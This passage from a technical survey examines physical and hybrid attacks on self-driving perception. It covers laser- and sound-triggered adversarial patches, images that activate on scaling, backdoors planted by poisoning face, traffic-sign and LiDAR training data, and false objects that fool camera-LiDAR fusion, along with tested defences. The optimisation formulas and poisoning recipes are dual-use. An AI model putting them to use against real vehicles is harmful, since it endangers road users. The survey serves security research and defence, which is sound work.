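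To model the lens noise, they filmed a view with and without the laser, averaged several frames of each, and subtracted one average from the other. Averaging reduces the camera's random noise, and the difference shows the light that the laser and lens added. The measured noise changed with the angle of the laser and differed considerably from the normal distribution that earlier researchers had assumed for scattering noise.

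The next table shows success rates in digital tests with a laser stripe and noise. In the two "Altering" columns, the attacker replaces one label with another.

| Method | Hiding | Creating | Altering, detector | Altering, classifier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPatch's optimisation of the patch alone | 10.7% | 0.5% | 14.4% | 35.1% | 15.2% |
| Alternating optimisation | 36.9% | 25.1% | 42.8% | 62.3% | 41.8% |
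| Alternating optimisation with measured noise and stripes | 97.6% | 95.5% | 99.6% | 85.0% | 94.4% |

Modelling the trigger realistically added 52.6 percentage points, about twice as much as the alternating optimisation did. The first row does not measure how well TPatch works with blur, which it was designed for.

Liu and colleagues then tested printed patches with a stationary vehicle, four cameras and a laser 30 metres away. They report average success rates of 99.8% for hiding, 88.4% for creating and 90.3% for altering, over the best 150 frames. These averages include trials without the laser, in which "success" means the patch stayed harmless. With the laser on, the averages are 99.6%, 79.0% and 84.4%. Results also varied greatly between cameras. On a phone whose sensor recorded an especially bright stripe, one patch created a false sign in only 23.3% of frames.

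### Fifty metres against seven

In the moving tests, researchers drove a car with a dashboard camera towards the patch at 5 km/h. The laser was 50 metres from the car, but the patch was never more than 15 metres from the car. Liu and colleagues report an average success rate of 91.9% for hiding and creating attacks, compared with 59% for TPatch at 7 metres. Both averages use the best 50 frames.

The 59% is the average of TPatch's 70% for hiding and 48% for creating at 7 metres, the greatest distance that Zhu and colleagues tested. At 5 metres, TPatch achieved 100% and 98%. The comparison therefore shows that a laser reaches much farther than sound, but it says little about which trigger works better within its range. Both groups also published results for longer windows at 5 km/h:

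| Attack | Hiding, best 50 frames | Hiding, best 150 frames | Creating, best 50 frames | Creating, best 150 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPatch, sound source beside the camera | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86.4% |
| L-HAWK, laser 50 m from the camera | 100% | 98.0% | 83.3% | 44.4% |

The cameras differed, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, L-HAWK's success rate for creating a false sign nearly halves when the sign has to last five seconds. In a stationary test, this attack also had almost no effect when the patch was more than 12 metres from the camera, because the patch then filled too few pixels. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 12 metres in less than a second.

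In tests at higher speeds, Liu and colleagues counted every frame between 15 metres and 1 metre from the patch. As speed rose from 10 to 50 km/h, the success rate fell from 100% to 84% for hiding, from 85.3% to 52% for creating, and from 69.3% to 32% for altering. They attribute the decline to the difficulty of keeping the laser on the camera. In a separate test of manual aiming, the success rate was 98.6% at 5 km/h and 65.3% at 20 km/h.

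In the driving tests, hiding was the easiest goal. Liu and colleagues suggest that the laser's green stripe covers the red of a stop sign. They do not report testing the laser on a sign without a patch, so the stripe alone may account for part of the hiding rate. Zhu and colleagues' 3.3% result ruled out this kind of effect from blur alone.

### What the attacker has to know

Both attacks assume that the attacker can obtain a camera of the same model as the victim's and knows the recognition model or a similar one. If he doesn't know the exact recognition model, he has to compute the patch for another one, and it may not transfer. In TPatch's simulations, patches transferred between the two versions of YOLO in an average of 86% of trials, but between YOLO and Faster R-CNN in only 49%. In L-HAWK's moving tests, patches computed for YOLO hid a real sign from Faster R-CNN in all of the best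 50 frames but never created a false one. Knowing the target model therefore matters much more for creating a false stop sign than for hiding a real one.

Knowledge of the camera is harder to replace. The laser has to match the camera's refresh rate, and the attacker can't see the camera's image to check the stripe's position. A wider stripe would cover the patch more reliably, but Liu and colleagues warn that it might disrupt detection in general and so disable the self-driving functions.

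Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid the camera problem in *SwitchPatch* by changing the scene. Their patch responds to coloured light projected onto it or to an object placed nearby, such as a traffic cone. The optimisation needs no information about the victim's camera, and one patch can have different effects under different triggers. In one example, green light makes a detector miss a stop sign, while a cone makes it read the sign as "No Passing". They also find that each additional goal makes an effective pattern harder to compute.

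The cone is convenient, but it is less selective than sound or a laser. Sound or a laser aimed at one car's camera does not affect the image in the next car, but every car that passes while the cone is in place is exposed to the same trigger. The attacker can still choose when to attack, but can single out one vehicle only if no other susceptible vehicle is within sight of the cone.

### Images that scaling or compression activates

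A digital image can also carry a dormant attack. *CAA* ("camouflaged adversarial attack"; Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the target's image processing as the trigger. Recognition systems commonly shrink images to a fixed size, and many images pass through JPEG compression. The altered image looks normal to a detector that inspects it before this processing, but becomes adversarial when the system scales or compresses it.

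The method adds two changes to the original image *x*. The attack change *a* varies gradually across the picture, while the camouflage change *c* consists mostly of fine detail. Suppose *a* adds 1 to each of two neighbouring pixels, and *c* subtracts 3 from the first and adds 3 to the second, so the pixels in the full-size image change by −2 and +4. If scaling averages the pair, the camouflage cancels out and leaves the attack change of +1.

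Formally, the camouflage solves

minimise *L*(*D*(*x* + *a* + *c*), *y*) over *c*

while the attack change solves

maximise *L*(*F*(*R*(*x* + *a* + *c*)), *y*) over *a*, subject to ‖*a* + *c*‖ ≤ *ε*

*D* is the model that checks the image, *F* is the target model, *R* is the scaling and compression, and *y* is the correct label. The loss *L* is large when a model's output is far from the correct label, and *ε* limits the total change. Since the attacker doesn't know the target's exact settings, Zou and colleagues train a generator with many random settings to produce *a*. They then compute *c* separately for each image. Both computations take place on the attacker's machine, and the attacker sends the target one finished file, so CAA is a single-stage digital attack under the definitions used here, although its effect is delayed.

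Before scaling and compression triggered the attack, the camouflage was far from complete, as ordinary classifiers correctly labeled just over 63% of the images. Classifiers trained on adversarial examples correctly labeled more than 84%. A separate detector passed 89.2% of the images as harmless, about four times the rate for other attacks. After scaling and compression, the images fooled the more robust classifiers up to 96.3% of the time on average.

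Camouflage also weakens the attack somewhat. Without the second computation, average success was 92.8%, but checking models labeled only 7.2% of the images correctly. With ten rounds of camouflage, they labeled 37.2% correctly, and average attack success fell to 91.6%. The full method uses 100 rounds.

If the target neither scales nor compresses its input, the attack stays dormant. The attacker can send test images to find out which operations the target performs, or give up the camouflage by scaling the image himself and submitting an ordinary adversarial example. Unlike with a triggered patch, he can't choose when CAA activates or whom it affects once the file is in circulation. However, CAA requires no equipment near the target and no prior knowledge of its model.

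### Which stage each defence breaks

A defence against the physical attacks can stop the trigger from distorting the picture, the activated patch from misleading the model, or a wrong detection from causing dangerous driving.

| Level | Defence | Stage it breaks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Sound-blocking material, or a filter on the motion sensor's signal | Sound trigger | Zhu and colleagues propose it without a test |
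| Sensor | Exposing rows in random order, or starting from a random row | Laser trigger | Liu and colleagues propose it without a test |
| Algorithm | Giving less weight to frames that suddenly lose quality | Trigger | Zhu and colleagues propose it without a test |
| Algorithm | Adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples | Activated patch | L-HAWK's success fell from 94.4% to 41.6%, and the detector's accuracy score from 45.4 to 34.5 |
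| Algorithm | Transforming the image before detection | Activated patch | L-HAWK's success fell from 94.4% to 68.6%, and the accuracy score from 45.4 to 28.8 |
| Algorithm | Patch detection | Activated patch | Three detectors found 99–100% of active L-HAWK patches and 2.5–4.7% of dormant ones |
| System | Cross-checks with LiDAR or a map of traffic signs | Effect on driving | Both groups propose LiDAR, and Zhu and colleagues also propose maps, without tests |

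The detection results confirm why an attacker would use a trigger, since a test car that surveys the road in advance will almost certainly miss the patch while it is inactive. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that two detection methods located TPatch even less well than a random pattern. A detector on the victim's own car can find the patch when it is active, but Liu and colleagues object that such detectors need too much computation for real-time use. PatchGuard, one of the detectors they tested, also provides a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within a stated set can change the output. However, a certificate for a patch may not cover a stripe or blur elsewhere in the image.

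Blocking the trigger looks more promising because the patch is nearly harmless without it. The attacker could switch to an ordinary patch, but a survey car can find that kind in advance, so sensor protection and patch detection complement each other. The case for sensor protection is limited because nobody in these studies has measured how much sound the shielding would stop, or whether random row exposure would make pictures of fast-moving objects worse.

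Adversarial training and image transformation both make the detector less accurate on ordinary scenes, which is a serious drawback in a car. The 41.6% that remained after adversarial training may also underestimate the danger, because an attacker who knows about the training can compute a new patch against the hardened model. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) shows this with another camera attack, in which a scratch on the lens distorts software's distance estimates. Re-optimising the attack defeated adversarial training. Removing lens flare reduced the effect but risked erasing real parts of the scene, and general image enhancement sometimes made the attack stronger. The study concludes that a defence probably has to inspect the optical path.

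At the system level, LiDAR can confirm that an obstacle is there, but it cannot read a sign. Liu and colleagues therefore describe sensor fusion as a way to limit the damage from L-HAWK, for example by stopping the car before a collision, rather than to detect the attack. A map can show that the camera has missed a permanent stop sign, but it helps less with temporary signs at roadworks.

CAA calls for a different remedy because transforming the image can itself trigger the attack. JPEG compression, a common defence, is one of the operations that activate it. Zou and colleagues still achieved a 94.3% success rate against a defence designed to remove adversarial noise, because the attack's gradual change to the image survives the cleaning. The attack's advantage depends on the detector examining the image before the target scales it. If the detector examined the scaled and compressed version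 that the model receives, the camouflage would be largely gone, leaving an ordinary adversarial example.

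## Tampering with the model in advance and triggering it in the scene

A triggered patch leaves the model unchanged, so the attacker has to distort the camera's picture at the right moment. An attacker who has already tampered with the model has an easier task in the scene, because an ordinary object can trigger the error. For example, traffic cones trigger the lane-detection backdoor mentioned earlier.

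### How a backdoor gets into a model

To plant a backdoor in a face recognition system, an attacker might add photographs of several people in sunglasses to the training data, all labelled with one employee's name. The developer trains the model, finds that it recognises people accurately in ordinary photographs, and deploys it. Later the attacker stands before the camera in sunglasses, and the model identifies him as the employee. If the developer outsources the training, the attacker may be able to alter the model's parameters directly. Either way, the attack is multi-stage and hybrid because the attacker tampers with the model digitally and later triggers the backdoor physically.

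Training on the poisoned data amounts to

minimise Σ *L*(*F*(*x*), *y*) + Σ *L*(*F*(*x*′), *t*) over the parameters of *F*

The first sum, the clean loss, covers the clean examples *x* with their correct labels *y*. The second sum, the trigger loss, covers the poisoned examples *x*′ with the attacker's chosen label *t*. *L* is large when the output of the model *F* is far from the label. The developer unknowingly minimises both sums together, because the training software adds up the errors on all examples without distinguishing poisoned ones from clean ones.

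Two separate measures describe the result:

clean accuracy = share of ordinary test images that the model labels correctly

attack success rate = share of test images with the trigger that the model labels *t*

A developer who tests the model on 1,000 ordinary images and finds 980 correct labels knows that its clean accuracy is 98%. If none of the images contains the trigger, the attack success rate could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

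### Everyday objects as triggers

Early research mostly used digital triggers, such as a block of pixels inserted into the image file, which require the attacker to have access to the image data at run time. Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tested whether everyday objects could serve as triggers instead. They photographed ten volunteers with and without seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They took 535 clean photographs and 2,670 with a trigger, indoors and outdoors, against various backgrounds.

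They then adapted three existing face recognition models to the volunteers, with poisoned photographs making up 25% of the training data. They used each volunteer in turn as the target and averaged the results.

| Model | Clean accuracy, six triggers | Attack success, six triggers | Clean accuracy, earrings | Attack success, earrings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 98–100% | 98–100% | 92% | 69% |
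| DenseNet | 90–99% | 81–98% | 63% | 85% |
| ResNet50 | 90–100% | 95–100% | 89% | 58% |

Models without a backdoor had a clean accuracy of 99–100% and an attack success rate of 10%, about what correct labelling alone would produce with ten people. The backdoors therefore worked, but some were easier to notice than the best results suggest, since a fall in accuracy from 100% to 90% might prompt a developer to investigate.

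Earrings failed because they sit away from the centre of the face, and face recognition models rely mainly on features near the centre. When Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the success rate rose from 69% to 99%. Moving sunglasses off the face reduced their success rate from 99% to 81%.

Because an attacker may not be able to photograph people wearing the trigger, the researchers also trained models on clean photographs onto which they had pasted pictures of sunglasses and a bandana. Real sunglasses and bandanas activated the resulting backdoors about as well as the pasted ones. This makes the digital stage much easier, since the attacker needs only existing photographs and image-editing software.

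In another test, the attacker controlled the photographs of only 10 of the 75 people in the training data and poisoned a quarter of those photographs. The attack still succeeded 100% of the time with sunglasses, 85% with dots and 68% with white tape.

The study's main weakness is its small scale. The test photographs show the same ten people and were all taken with the same phone. A poisoning rate of 25% is also high, since it means adding about 143 faces to about 428 clean training photographs. The added faces carry a chosen label, which is the wrong name for most of them.

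### Why a shift of three pixels can disarm a backdoor

*Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) reports a less alarming result. The researchers trained classifiers on small images in which the trigger, a square of 3 by 3 pixels, always appeared in the same corner. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with the trigger in that position, but less than 50% of the time when it was moved by two or three pixels. Darkening the trigger's grey pixels also sharply reduced the success rate. A camera rarely records an object at the same place and brightness twice, so such a backdoor would often fail in the physical world.

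This fragility suggested a defence in which the system shrinks each image slightly and places it at a random position within a blank border before classifying it. On one classifier, this cut the attack success rate from 100% to 1.6%, but it also reduced accuracy on clean images from 91.9% to 87.6%. When Li and colleagues randomly flipped, shrank and moved the poisoned images during training, the success rate under the same defence returned to 100%. They also photographed a few printed images from near and far. The backdoor trained with random changes worked on all of them, while the ordinary one failed.

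Differences in the training images largely explain the disagreement with Wenger and colleagues. They photographed real objects in many settings, and their training software flipped the images, rotated them by up to 30° and shifted them by up to 10% of their width. A shift of two or three pixels in a picture 32 pixels wide is 6–9% of its width, within that range, so their models had already learned to recognise a trigger that moves. Developers routinely make such random changes to improve accuracy, and may unknowingly strengthen a backdoor.

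Later attacks deliberately build in this variation. *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work in which attackers poisoned the data with many real photographs of a T-shirt, then added more from the conditions in which the attack had done badly. Others simulated changes in the trigger's geometry or produced varied examples with an image generator. These attacks use the same principle as expectation over transformation, except that here the model learns the variation.

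### A trigger made of reflected laser light

Simulating the trigger is harder for LiDAR, which records the position and strength of each laser reflection. In *MOBA*, short for "material-oriented backdoor attack", Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) chose the trigger's material for its reflections. Polished metal acts like a mirror and sends a strong pulse back only when the laser hits it almost head-on, while a rough white surface scatters light in many directions. They scored each candidate as

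score = 0.2 × mirror-like reflection + 0.8 × scattered reflection

The formula correctly predicted the best material but was a poor guide to the others. It ranked titanium dioxide, a white pigment, first (0.26), followed by aluminium (0.21), copper (0.20) and paper (0.17). In physical tests, titanium dioxide also did best, at 95.9%, and copper reached 78.4%. But aluminium reached only 37.3%, less than any of the three paper versions, which scored 46–51%.

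The attacker inserts a simulated trigger into existing LiDAR scans, without knowing the angle at which a laser will later hit the real one. The researchers therefore averaged a standard model of rough surfaces over all angles:

*R* ≈ (*ρ*/π) · (*A* + 4*B*/3π)

*R* is the strength of the simulated reflection, and *ρ* is the share of light that the material scatters. *A* and *B* depend on the material's roughness. With the paper's values for the pigment, *R* is about 0.26 from every direction. The simulation also gives the trigger fewer points when the vehicle is farther away, as a real scan would.

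In the main experiments, the researchers poisoned 15% of the training data. They put the trigger, disguised as a common sticker, on a vehicle's rear window and shrank the vehicle's labeled box. They then recorded about 500 real samples with the physical trigger. On three LiDAR detectors, the reported success rate was 90–94%, compared with 34–50% for two earlier attacks. For this goal, the success rate measures how much the detected box shrinks, not the share of attempts that succeeded. The earlier attacks also had to use MOBA's small flat trigger, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

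When the goal was to make the vehicle disappear, the success rate was the share of boxes that vanished. The attack achieved 95.3% on a LiDAR detector and 58.3% on one that also used a camera. It did not alter the camera images, so the camera probably gave some protection, though far from enough.

At lower poisoning rates, the shrinking attack weakened at different speeds:

| Share of training data poisoned | LiDAR detector | LiDAR and camera |
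|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70.0% | 65% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 69% |
| 15% | 93.9% | 95.9% |

On the detector with both sensors, the attack succeeded 79.6% of the time when every point of the simulated trigger had the same strength, 91.8% when the strengths were random, and 95.9% when the reflection model set them. Most of the improvement therefore came from random variation rather than from modelling the physics, which fits what Li and colleagues found with images.

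### A relation between objects as the trigger

In CIS-BA, the trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead, and any person and any umbrella will do. Zhao and colleagues define it by the positions of the boxes in the training labels:

- the person's left and right edges both lie between the umbrella's left and right edges;
- the top of the person's box lies between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box.

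The attacker searches the dataset for pairs that meet these conditions and changes their labels, for example from "person" to "stop sign", or deletes the person's label. The attacker doesn't add or edit any images, so a dishonest contractor who labels data could carry out the attack. In a public collection of 118,287 images, 1,779 met the conditions, a poisoning rate of 1.5%. The detectors' accuracy score on ordinary images fell by at most 0.9 points.

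Zhao and colleagues tested two versions of the YOLO detector on nine videos. Six varied the light, the viewing angle and the distance, up to 17 metres. Average success in those six was between 98.8% and 99.7%, whether the goal was to mislabel the person or to hide them. In the other three, the umbrella moved in and out of the trigger position, and average success was between 95.4% and 98.0%. When the trigger conditions were not met, the backdoor activated by mistake in 0.5% to 3.9% of frames on average, and in 11% in the worst case. Most of these errors occurred when the umbrella was near the edge of the permitted range. The videos contain thousands of frames but few people and umbrellas, so the percentages are less precise than they look.

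A relation is a robust trigger because it survives changes of colour and light, but it is hard to restrict to chosen targets. Pedestrians who happen to carry umbrellas would activate the backdoor on any rainy day, which could be disastrous but could also expose the backdoor. If the trigger is as common in the test set of 5,000 images as in the training set, about 75 test images contain it. Errors on those images barely affect the average accuracy, but a developer who checked people with umbrellas separately would notice them.

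### A trigger that appears only under ultraviolet light

*FRBAT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) gives the attacker more control over timing. The attacker marks a traffic sign with transparent fluorescent ink, then shines an ultraviolet lamp on it to make the ink glow green. Until then, the sign looks normal to people and the model reads it correctly. The attack resembles the triggered patches of the previous section, but the error comes from a backdoor in the model.

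The researchers drew a random four-cornered shape on each poisoned training image, covering about 5% of the image, and filled it with colours sampled from photographs of the glowing ink. Because the shape, size and position vary, the attacker does not have to reproduce an exact pattern on the sign. The researchers poisoned 5% of the images in three traffic-sign datasets. In digital tests, the attack succeeded about 97% of the time on each dataset, averaged across four classifiers.

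At a lower poisoning rate of 1%, one classifier still gave the attacker's label in 91.1% of trials on the large German collection, but in only 8.8% on the smaller Belgian one. The rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how much poison an attacker needs, because 1% of a large collection contains many more examples.

The physical tests took place by day and by night, 1 to 4 metres from the sign and at angles of up to 25° to either side. Where the glowing pattern was clearly visible, the success rate ranged from 50% to 100%. The rate was much higher at night, and in some combinations the pattern did not show clearly enough to give a result. Wu and colleagues explain that the lamp's light spreads out with distance and is too weak in daylight. A moving car also has to recognise a traffic sign from much farther away than the few metres tested.

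### Two variants that leave the training data alone

An attacker who cannot reach the training data may be able to put the hidden behaviour somewhere else. Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *PatchBackdoor*, put it in the camera's view. Many cameras always see some fixed surface, such as a wall or the car's own bonnet. The attacker sticks a patch there, and the patch makes the unmodified model behave as if it had a backdoor. He computes the patch *p* by solving

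minimise *α* · *L*(*F*(*x* + *p*), *F*(*x*)) + (1 − *α*) · *L*(*F*(*x* + *p* + *c*), *t*) over *p*

The plus signs mean adding the patch *p* or the trigger object *c* to the image *x*. The first term is small when the patch leaves the model's normal output unchanged, and the second is small when the patch and trigger together produce the attacker's label *t*. The weight *α* balances the two terms. The formula has the same two parts as backdoor training, but the attacker adjusts the patch's pixels instead of the model's parameters. The attacker needs no labelled data, because the model's output *F*(*x*) serves as the label.

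Yuan and colleagues prepare the patch for the physical world by photographing a printed board of coloured squares at the intended place and learning from it how the surface and camera change shapes and colours. They report success rates of 93–99% across several image classifiers and demonstrate the attack in real scenes. The attacker needs to read the model's parameters but not change them. Both of the attacker's steps against the target are physical, so the attack is multi-stage but not hybrid.

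Sadi, Talukder and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, hide the attack in the accelerator, the chip that carries out the model's calculations. They use a universal perturbation, a single noise pattern *v* that changes the model's answer for most images:

*F*(*x* + *v*) ≠ *F*(*x*) for most *x*

Malicious software or a hidden circuit places rows of noise between the rows of the image and repeats the corresponding weights in the model's first calculation. If a pixel is 5, the noise is 1 and the weight is 2, the chip computes 2 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 12, the same result as for a pixel of 6. The image that arrived from the camera was clean, so a detector that inspects it finds nothing.

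This attack needs no poisoned data and almost no knowledge of the model beyond its task. Malicious software or a hidden circuit activates it, rather than an object in the scene, so the attack is entirely digital. Sadi and colleagues demonstrated it on several models in a simulation of the software and chip. An attacker with that much control over a system could also change its output directly, so the main advantage of the noise is concealment. The attacker gives up precision in return, because any wrong answer meets the condition above.

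### What the defences look for

Backdoor research received public funding early. Wenger and colleagues cite TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. They also used their own models to test four published defences that no one had previously evaluated on physical triggers.

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model. For each label *t*, it searches for the smallest pattern *m* that turns almost any image into that label:

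minimise size of *m* subject to *F*(*x* with *m*) = *t* for most images *x*

If one label needs a far smaller pattern than the others, the defence reports a backdoor.

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures filter the training data by running the images through the model and recording how strongly its neurons respond. Activation Clustering looks for a separate group of responses, and Spectral Signatures looks for statistical outliers. STRIP checks images at run time by blending each one with several clean images. The model should give the blends the same label if the image contains a strong trigger, but it gives blends of an ordinary image many different labels.

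| Defence | Assumption | Detection of physical triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | The trigger is a small pattern that works on any image | 0–60% of models with a backdoor |
| Activation Clustering | Poisoned images activate different neurons | 41–54% of poisoned images |
| Spectral Signatures | Poisoned images are outliers inside the model | 41–45% of poisoned images |
| STRIP | The trigger survives blending | 11–41% of images with a trigger |

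The ranges cover the six triggers other than earrings. Activation Clustering also wrongly flagged 58–74% of the clean images, which makes it useless in practice. Removing the images that Spectral Signatures flagged and retraining the model lowered the attack success rate by less than 2%.

The filters fail because sunglasses and bandanas are real objects, which activate many of the same neurons as ordinary faces. STRIP fails because such objects fade when blended with another picture, while a block of bright pixels stays visible. Trigger size only partly explains why Neural Cleanse fails. It found 60% of the backdoors triggered by dots and none of those triggered by a bandana, but it also missed every backdoor triggered by a small tattoo. But against the digital triggers in Li and colleagues' tests, Neural Cleanse reduced the success rate to 1.4% or less.

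None of these everyday objects was designed to defeat a defence, so an adaptive attack, discussed later, could do even better.

The newer triggers violate further assumptions behind existing defences. CIS-BA has no single pattern to reconstruct, and every training image is genuine. Its trigger is the relation between a person and an umbrella. A run-time check that overlays parts of other images disrupts this relation and so removes the signal it is meant to detect. In a test of 30 images, the check flagged 16.7% of the mislabelling attempts and 3.3% of the hiding attempts. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that influenced the output, revealed no suspicious spot. MOBA's trigger consists of laser reflections, so a search for patterns of camera pixels does not cover it. PatchBackdoor and the accelerator attack leave both the training data and the model's parameters clean, so inspecting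 them does not reveal the attack.

Some methods repair the model without first finding the trigger. Fine-pruning removes neurons that ordinary images barely activate, and others retrain the model on clean data. Their results against the fluorescent trigger depended heavily on the dataset. One retraining method, FT-SAM, cut the attack's success rate from 94.5% to 0.5% on the German signs but only from 95.3% to 93.9% on the Belgian ones. Fine-pruning worked only on the Belgian signs. A developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure the attack's success rate, so cannot tell whether a repair has worked.

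Checking the labels may be more promising. The attacks by Wenger, Chaturvedi, Zhao, Wu and their colleagues all rely on labels that contradict the image or scan, such as a person labelled as a stop sign. A developer could check for these without knowing the trigger, by comparing the labels with the output of a model trained on separate data. But some backdoors work with correct labels. One succeeded in 95.6–98.7% of Li and colleagues' digital tests, and Zhao and colleagues cite another that uses clothing as a physical trigger.

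## Coordinated deception of several sensors

A second sensor can weaken an attack on the first, as a camera probably did with the LiDAR backdoor of Chaturvedi and colleagues. Researchers who demonstrate an attack on one sensor therefore often recommend sensor fusion as the remedy, but Khan and colleagues point out that these researchers don't test whether fusion stops their attack. An attacker who accounts for both sensors may still succeed.

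### How fusion should reject a false reading

Software can combine sensor data before or after it detects objects. Late fusion is the box-matching design described earlier, in which each sensor has its own detector. The software matches a LiDAR box *B* with a camera box *b* if

overlap(project(*B*), *b*) > *τ*

Here "project" turns the three-dimensional LiDAR box into a flat box in the image. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and *τ* is the threshold for a match. Two boxes of equal size that share half their area have an overlap of 0.5/1.5, or 0.33.

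In early fusion, the software joins the data first and runs one detector on the result:

fused data = [*φ*(*I*), *ψ*(*T* · *C*)]

*I* is the camera image and *C* is the point cloud, the 3D points that the LiDAR measured. The calibration *T* converts positions relative to the LiDAR into positions relative to the camera. The functions *φ* and *ψ* extract features from the image and the points, and the brackets mean that the software puts these features side by side.

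Both designs need to know which pixel shows a given point. If the point is *X* metres to the right of the camera's axis and *Z* metres ahead, its column in the picture is

*u* = *u*₀ + *f* · *X*/*Z*

where *u*₀ is the centre column and *f* is the focal length in pixels. The row follows in the same way from the point's height. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a point 2 metres to the right and 20 metres ahead appears 70 pixels to the right of the centre.

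Suppose an attacker fires laser pulses at a LiDAR so that it records a car-shaped group of points in an empty lane. The points project onto camera pixels that show only asphalt. In late fusion, no camera box matches the false LiDAR box. In early fusion, the detector receives a car's shape with a road's appearance and should give it a low score.

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether this happens. They simulated up to 200 false LiDAR points, placed 5 to 8 metres in front of the car without regard to the camera. With 60 points or more, the attack consistently deceived three LiDAR-only detectors. It generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of four fusion detectors. The fourth remained vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.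 Fusion therefore gives real protection against an attacker who ignores the camera.

According to *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021), designers usually defend sensor fusion by assuming that nobody can attack every sensor at once, and that some fusion algorithm can therefore always rely on a sensor that still works. But the car may not be running that algorithm. A disagreement between sensors also doesn't show which one is wrong, and if the attacker makes them agree, there is no disagreement to detect.

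### One object that misleads both sensors

Cao and colleagues looked for a single physical change that would affect both camera and LiDAR. A sticker changes an object's colours but barely affects LiDAR, so they changed the object's shape, which alters both the picture and the laser reflections. They started with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moved the corners of the model's small surfaces. The result looks like a worn or damaged cone, but the car's software fails to detect it.

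The altered shape *S*′ is the solution of

minimise E[*A*(*v*(*S*′)) + *λ* · *Q*(*S*′, *S*)] over *S*′, subject to *d*(*S*′, *S*) ≤ *ε*

*S* is the original shape, and each *v* is a random rotation and position on the road, as in expectation over transformation. *A* measures how confidently the software detects the object. *Q* penalises rough surfaces, which are hard to print, and any part that would lie below the road. No corner can move farther than *d*.

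Cao and colleagues attacked the late fusion in Baidu Apollo and Autoware, two open-source systems for automated driving. Both combine detections by hand-written rules, which are easy to inspect but have no gradient the attacker can use. For *A*, the researchers therefore used the sum of the camera and LiDAR detectors' confidences. If neither detector reports the object, the rules have no detections of it to combine.

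LiDAR software poses another difficulty, because it often divides space into cells and counts the points in each. A point is either inside a cell or outside it, so the count jumps as the point crosses the boundary, and moving the point slightly anywhere else has no effect. An optimisation that relies on gradual improvement has nothing to work with. For a cell with sides of length 1, a standard smooth replacement gives each point the weight

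(1 − |Δ*x*|) · (1 − |Δ*y*|) · (1 − |Δ*z*|)

where the three differences are the point's distances from the centre of the cell. A point 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 from the centre gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, although it lies inside the cell and should count as 1. Cao and colleagues replaced each distance |Δ| with

½ + ½ tanh(*μ*(|Δ| − ½))

where *μ* sets the steepness. This curve stays near 0 inside the cell and near 1 outside it, but has no jump. The point in the example now gets a weight of about 1.0.

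In digital tests with three types of object, each in 100 recorded driving scenes, the attack succeeded more than 91% of the time. An object designed for one fusion algorithm also worked against another in about 75% of trials. The researchers also 3D-printed their objects for physical tests. A LiDAR on a real vehicle failed to detect a printed object in 107 of 108 frames, and in a miniature scene both sensors missed one at 85–90% of 20 random positions. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

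This is strong evidence that one object can defeat both detectors. But the full-size printed test used only LiDAR, the test of both sensors was in miniature, and the collisions took place in a simulator. The attacker also needs full knowledge of the fusion algorithm or a similar one, and recordings of the road where the object will be placed. Under the definitions used here, the attack is a single-stage physical one, since the attacker only has to put the object down.

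### False points that the camera cannot contradict

Hallyburton and colleagues found a way to deceive fusion without touching the camera or knowing anything about the detector. A single camera records an object's direction but not its distance. In the earlier example, a point 2 metres to the right and 20 metres ahead appeared 70 pixels from the centre. A point 4 metres to the right and 40 metres ahead appears in the same place, because the ratio *X*/*Z* is the same.

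All the positions that project into one bounding box in the camera image form a pyramid with its tip at the camera. The attack is named after the frustum, a slice of such a pyramid. The attacker places false LiDAR points inside the frustum of a real car, either in front of the car or behind it. The points project onto pixels that show a car, so they appear consistent with the camera image.

In one example, a real car 25 metres away produced 238 LiDAR points. Hallyburton and colleagues added 20 random points about 7 metres behind it, and a fusion detector reported the car at the false position instead of the real one. Some detectors report only one object for each camera box, so a false car replaces the real one. A random cluster of points worked almost as well as points that formed the outline of a car.

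The researchers simulated the attack more than 75 million times on seven detectors, three with LiDAR alone and four with fusion. They varied the number of false points from 2 to 200, and their position from 10 metres in front of the real car to 30 metres behind it. Nearly 100% of real cars 15 to 40 metres away were "attackable", meaning that at least one combination of number and position created a false object. At 35 metres, some combination also hid about half of the real cars from every detector except one.

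These percentages assume that the attacker always picks a combination that works for the scene, although he cannot see the detector's output, so they are not success rates for a single attempt. False points too close to the real car fail because the detector merges them and the car into one object.

The physical experiment was more limited. The researchers put the attacker's equipment behind a target car and placed stable clusters of points at chosen distances from the car, which moved in some trials. The equipment and the victim's LiDAR stayed still, but on a road the victim would be moving and the laser would have to follow its sensor. The experiment shows that an attacker can put the points in the right place, while the evidence that detectors accept them comes from simulation.

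### Two false signals that agree

An attacker who wants an object to appear on an empty road needs to fake both the camera image and the LiDAR points, because no real object is there to produce either. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) proposes projecting an infrared pattern into the scene for the camera while injecting false points into the LiDAR. The two signals would arrive at the same time and represent the same pedestrian or car. Both are physical, so the proposed attack is coordinated but not hybrid.

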